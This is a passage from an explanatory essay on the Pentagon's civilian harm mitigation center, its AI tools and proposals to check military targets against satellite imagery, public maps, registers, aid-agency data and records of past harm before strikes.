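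The Pentagon and its inspector general disagree about whether nine people are enough to comply with the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the department complied because the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the center specific tasks, and that the data platform was supposed to support three of the center's nine legal purposes. The office concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own casualty policy. A lawmaker went further at a House hearing, telling Pentagon officials, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm" (Army Times, 2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* also treats the violation as established.

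ProPublica reported that ten Democratic lawmakers led by Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth, pressing him to preserve the program. A letter cannot force the Pentagon to hire anyone, and the center's case shows that requiring an office to exist guarantees little. A law that specified the work, such as comparing every fixed target with outside data before a war, would be harder to satisfy with a token staff.

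*Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman and Fadel, 2026) reported at the end of August that the department was considering restoring part of the civilian protection program after objections from top military officials. But in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026). Colby's office expected to finish reviewing the department's policy by December 31, 2026, so the 2023 instruction could still change.

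### The center's AI tools

While the center was losing staff, it worked on two tools of the kind an automated check would need. One uses the Maven Smart System to give commands a fuller picture of civilian life in an area. Officers already choose targets on that system, so the information should be harder to overlook there. The other is a prototype assistant that answers staff officers' questions from the center's data. The Intercept reports that in an Army exercise it cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97 percent.

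This figure does not show whether the faster assessments found the right schools and clinics. The assistant also depends on people to keep its data current, and the center now has far fewer of them.

### Which errors outside data could catch

No single outside source covers every kind of error. The table gives rough judgments, not test results, for four mistakes: an embassy that has moved, a school that a database lists as a barracks, a flour warehouse mistaken for a rocket store, and displaced families missing from a casualty estimate.

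| Source | Moved embassy | School listed as barracks | Flour warehouse | Displaced families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent satellite imagery | Unlikely | Likely, if it has a playground | Unlikely | Unlikely, if they are indoors |
| Public maps and business listings | Likely | Likely | Possible | No |
| Official registers | Likely, from a list of embassies | Likely | Possible, from a business register | No |
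| Aid agencies' coordinates | No | Unlikely | Only if it stores food aid | Possible |
| Records of past harm | No | No | No | Indirectly, if past estimates were too low |

Commercial satellite imagery is the easiest of these to get for enemy territory, because nobody on the ground has to cooperate. Besides missing a change of tenant, it can fail when clouds hide a site for weeks or when an army disguises a building or sets up a decoy.

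A commercial image isn't necessarily independent evidence either, because US intelligence agencies buy commercial imagery and the same image may already be in the target file. Even if the image is new, the label "barracks" can influence how an analyst interprets it if the analyst sees the label first. A better procedure would use an image taken after the latest one in the file and have an analyst or program describe the building before seeing its label.

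### Comparing targets with public maps

The experts who proposed checking targets against Google Maps after the Minab strike wanted software to find the mismatches and people to review them.

Such a program could take a target's outline and function code from the military database and find every public listing in or near that outline. If the code was for a barracks and a listing was for a girls' school, the program would suspend the target. An analyst would look at the photographs, the date of the listing and recent imagery, then record a decision. To avoid revealing targets through its searches, the military would have to download map data for a whole region and run the comparison on its own network. It would also have to refresh that copy regularly.

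Coverage is the first weakness. Shops and schools in a capital city are more likely to have listings than those in a village, and war can close a business without anyone deleting its entry. A marker may also be at the gate rather than on the building, or on the wrong side of the street. The program should therefore treat a listing as a reason to look more closely, but never treat a missing listing as evidence that a building is military.

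People can also manipulate public maps. An armed group could label a weapons store as a school, and would have more reason to do so once it knew the label might delay an attack. OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, keeps a public history of changes, so an analyst could see whether the label was eight years old or had appeared last week. Years of dated photographs would be harder to fake than a label. Because a person reviews each mismatch, a false label would delay an attack but would not protect the building permanently.

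Copying is harder to spot. Ten websites may show the same school because nine of them copied it from the first. GeoNames, a free database of place names, takes many of its entries from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which also supplies data for targeting. A match between GeoNames and a target file could therefore mean that both used the same agency record. As with the entries in Sami's profile, the program should count listings with the same origin only once.

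The invented command's first program left 23 wrong targets among about 925 cleared files, mostly because of errors it shared with the nominations. Suppose a check against public maps flagged 40 percent of those 23 and 4 percent of the other files. Analysts would receive about 45 more alerts, spend 90 hours on them and find nine wrong targets. That is ten hours for each error found, compared with about 31 hours when they reviewed every file that relied on old records.

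The other 14 wrong targets would still get through. Adding the 185 hours that analysts already spend on alerts would bring the total to 275 hours, more than the 240 that 20 analysts can work in a day. The command would need three more analysts or fewer nominations.

### Registers and aid agencies

A school register should be more complete than a business directory, because an education ministry needs it to pay teachers and assign pupils. The register is also independent of MIDB in the relevant sense, because the ministry did not compile it to find targets. A health ministry's list of hospitals has the same advantage.

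But a register may give only street addresses, and converting them into coordinates can introduce errors. In Belgrade, officers had the right address for their target and still chose the wrong building. Registers also omit informal schools in camps, and may keep listing a clinic after its staff have fled. An enemy government could withhold its register during a war or add false entries. A copy from before the war would be safer from tampering, but would miss any sites that opened later.

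Aid agencies are the best source for places that opened recently, such as a field clinic or a shelter in a sports hall. Their staff are often inside the building, so they don't depend on anyone else's map. Under the 2023 instruction, commands must have ways to take no-strike nominations from these organizations and from humanitarian notification systems. These sources cover only the places where agencies work, so an ordinary state school like the one in Minab might never appear in their data. Some agencies may also keep their locations secret after what happened to notified hospitals in Syria.

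An aid agency may also have built its map of schools from the ministry's register, so the record should say how the agency knows.

### Records of past harm and Lewis's 2026 remarks

Records of past harm seldom show that a particular building is civilian, unless an earlier strike hit the same place. They are more useful for finding weaknesses in the checks. If investigators keep finding more people in apartment blocks than the command estimated, it can raise the numbers in its tables. If most errors involve former military buildings, it can send files on such buildings to analysts first.

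The military's own records may repeat its mistakes, as its count of dead fighters at Tokhar did. Outside groups such as Airwars have more independent records because they collect reports from local media and residents, but several reports may trace back to one witness. These groups also learn little about places where nobody can safely speak or publish.

A command also needs a way to receive such records. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to the responsible command, but the command had no way to accept it. The Pentagon directed the group to the Center of Excellence instead, The Intercept reports. In May, CENTCOM's commander said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used in the Iran campaign, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. Not all of those reports are proven,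 but a single investigation can't show how often pre-strike checks were wrong.

Larry Lewis, whose earlier work at CNA proposed alerts for drone crews, made a similar point when O'Connor interviewed him for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Lewis said that civilian casualties had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it only copied existing military tasks. For Lewis, the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterward, not whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Without those checks, a military can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

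The pupils in Minab died on the first day of the war, so checking afterward would not have saved them. But it could have changed the tools the military took into the war, since evidence that misidentification was a leading cause of civilian deaths had been available for years.

Lewis also said that "militaries rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools", and so don't get them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces mainly use targeting systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. However, several Army units asked for access to the center's prototype after the exercise, which suggests that some staffs want such tools once they have seen one work.

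A military could use its contracts to require that a targeting system compare every fixed site with at least one outside source, show where each record came from, and save the result for comparison with what investigators find after the strike.
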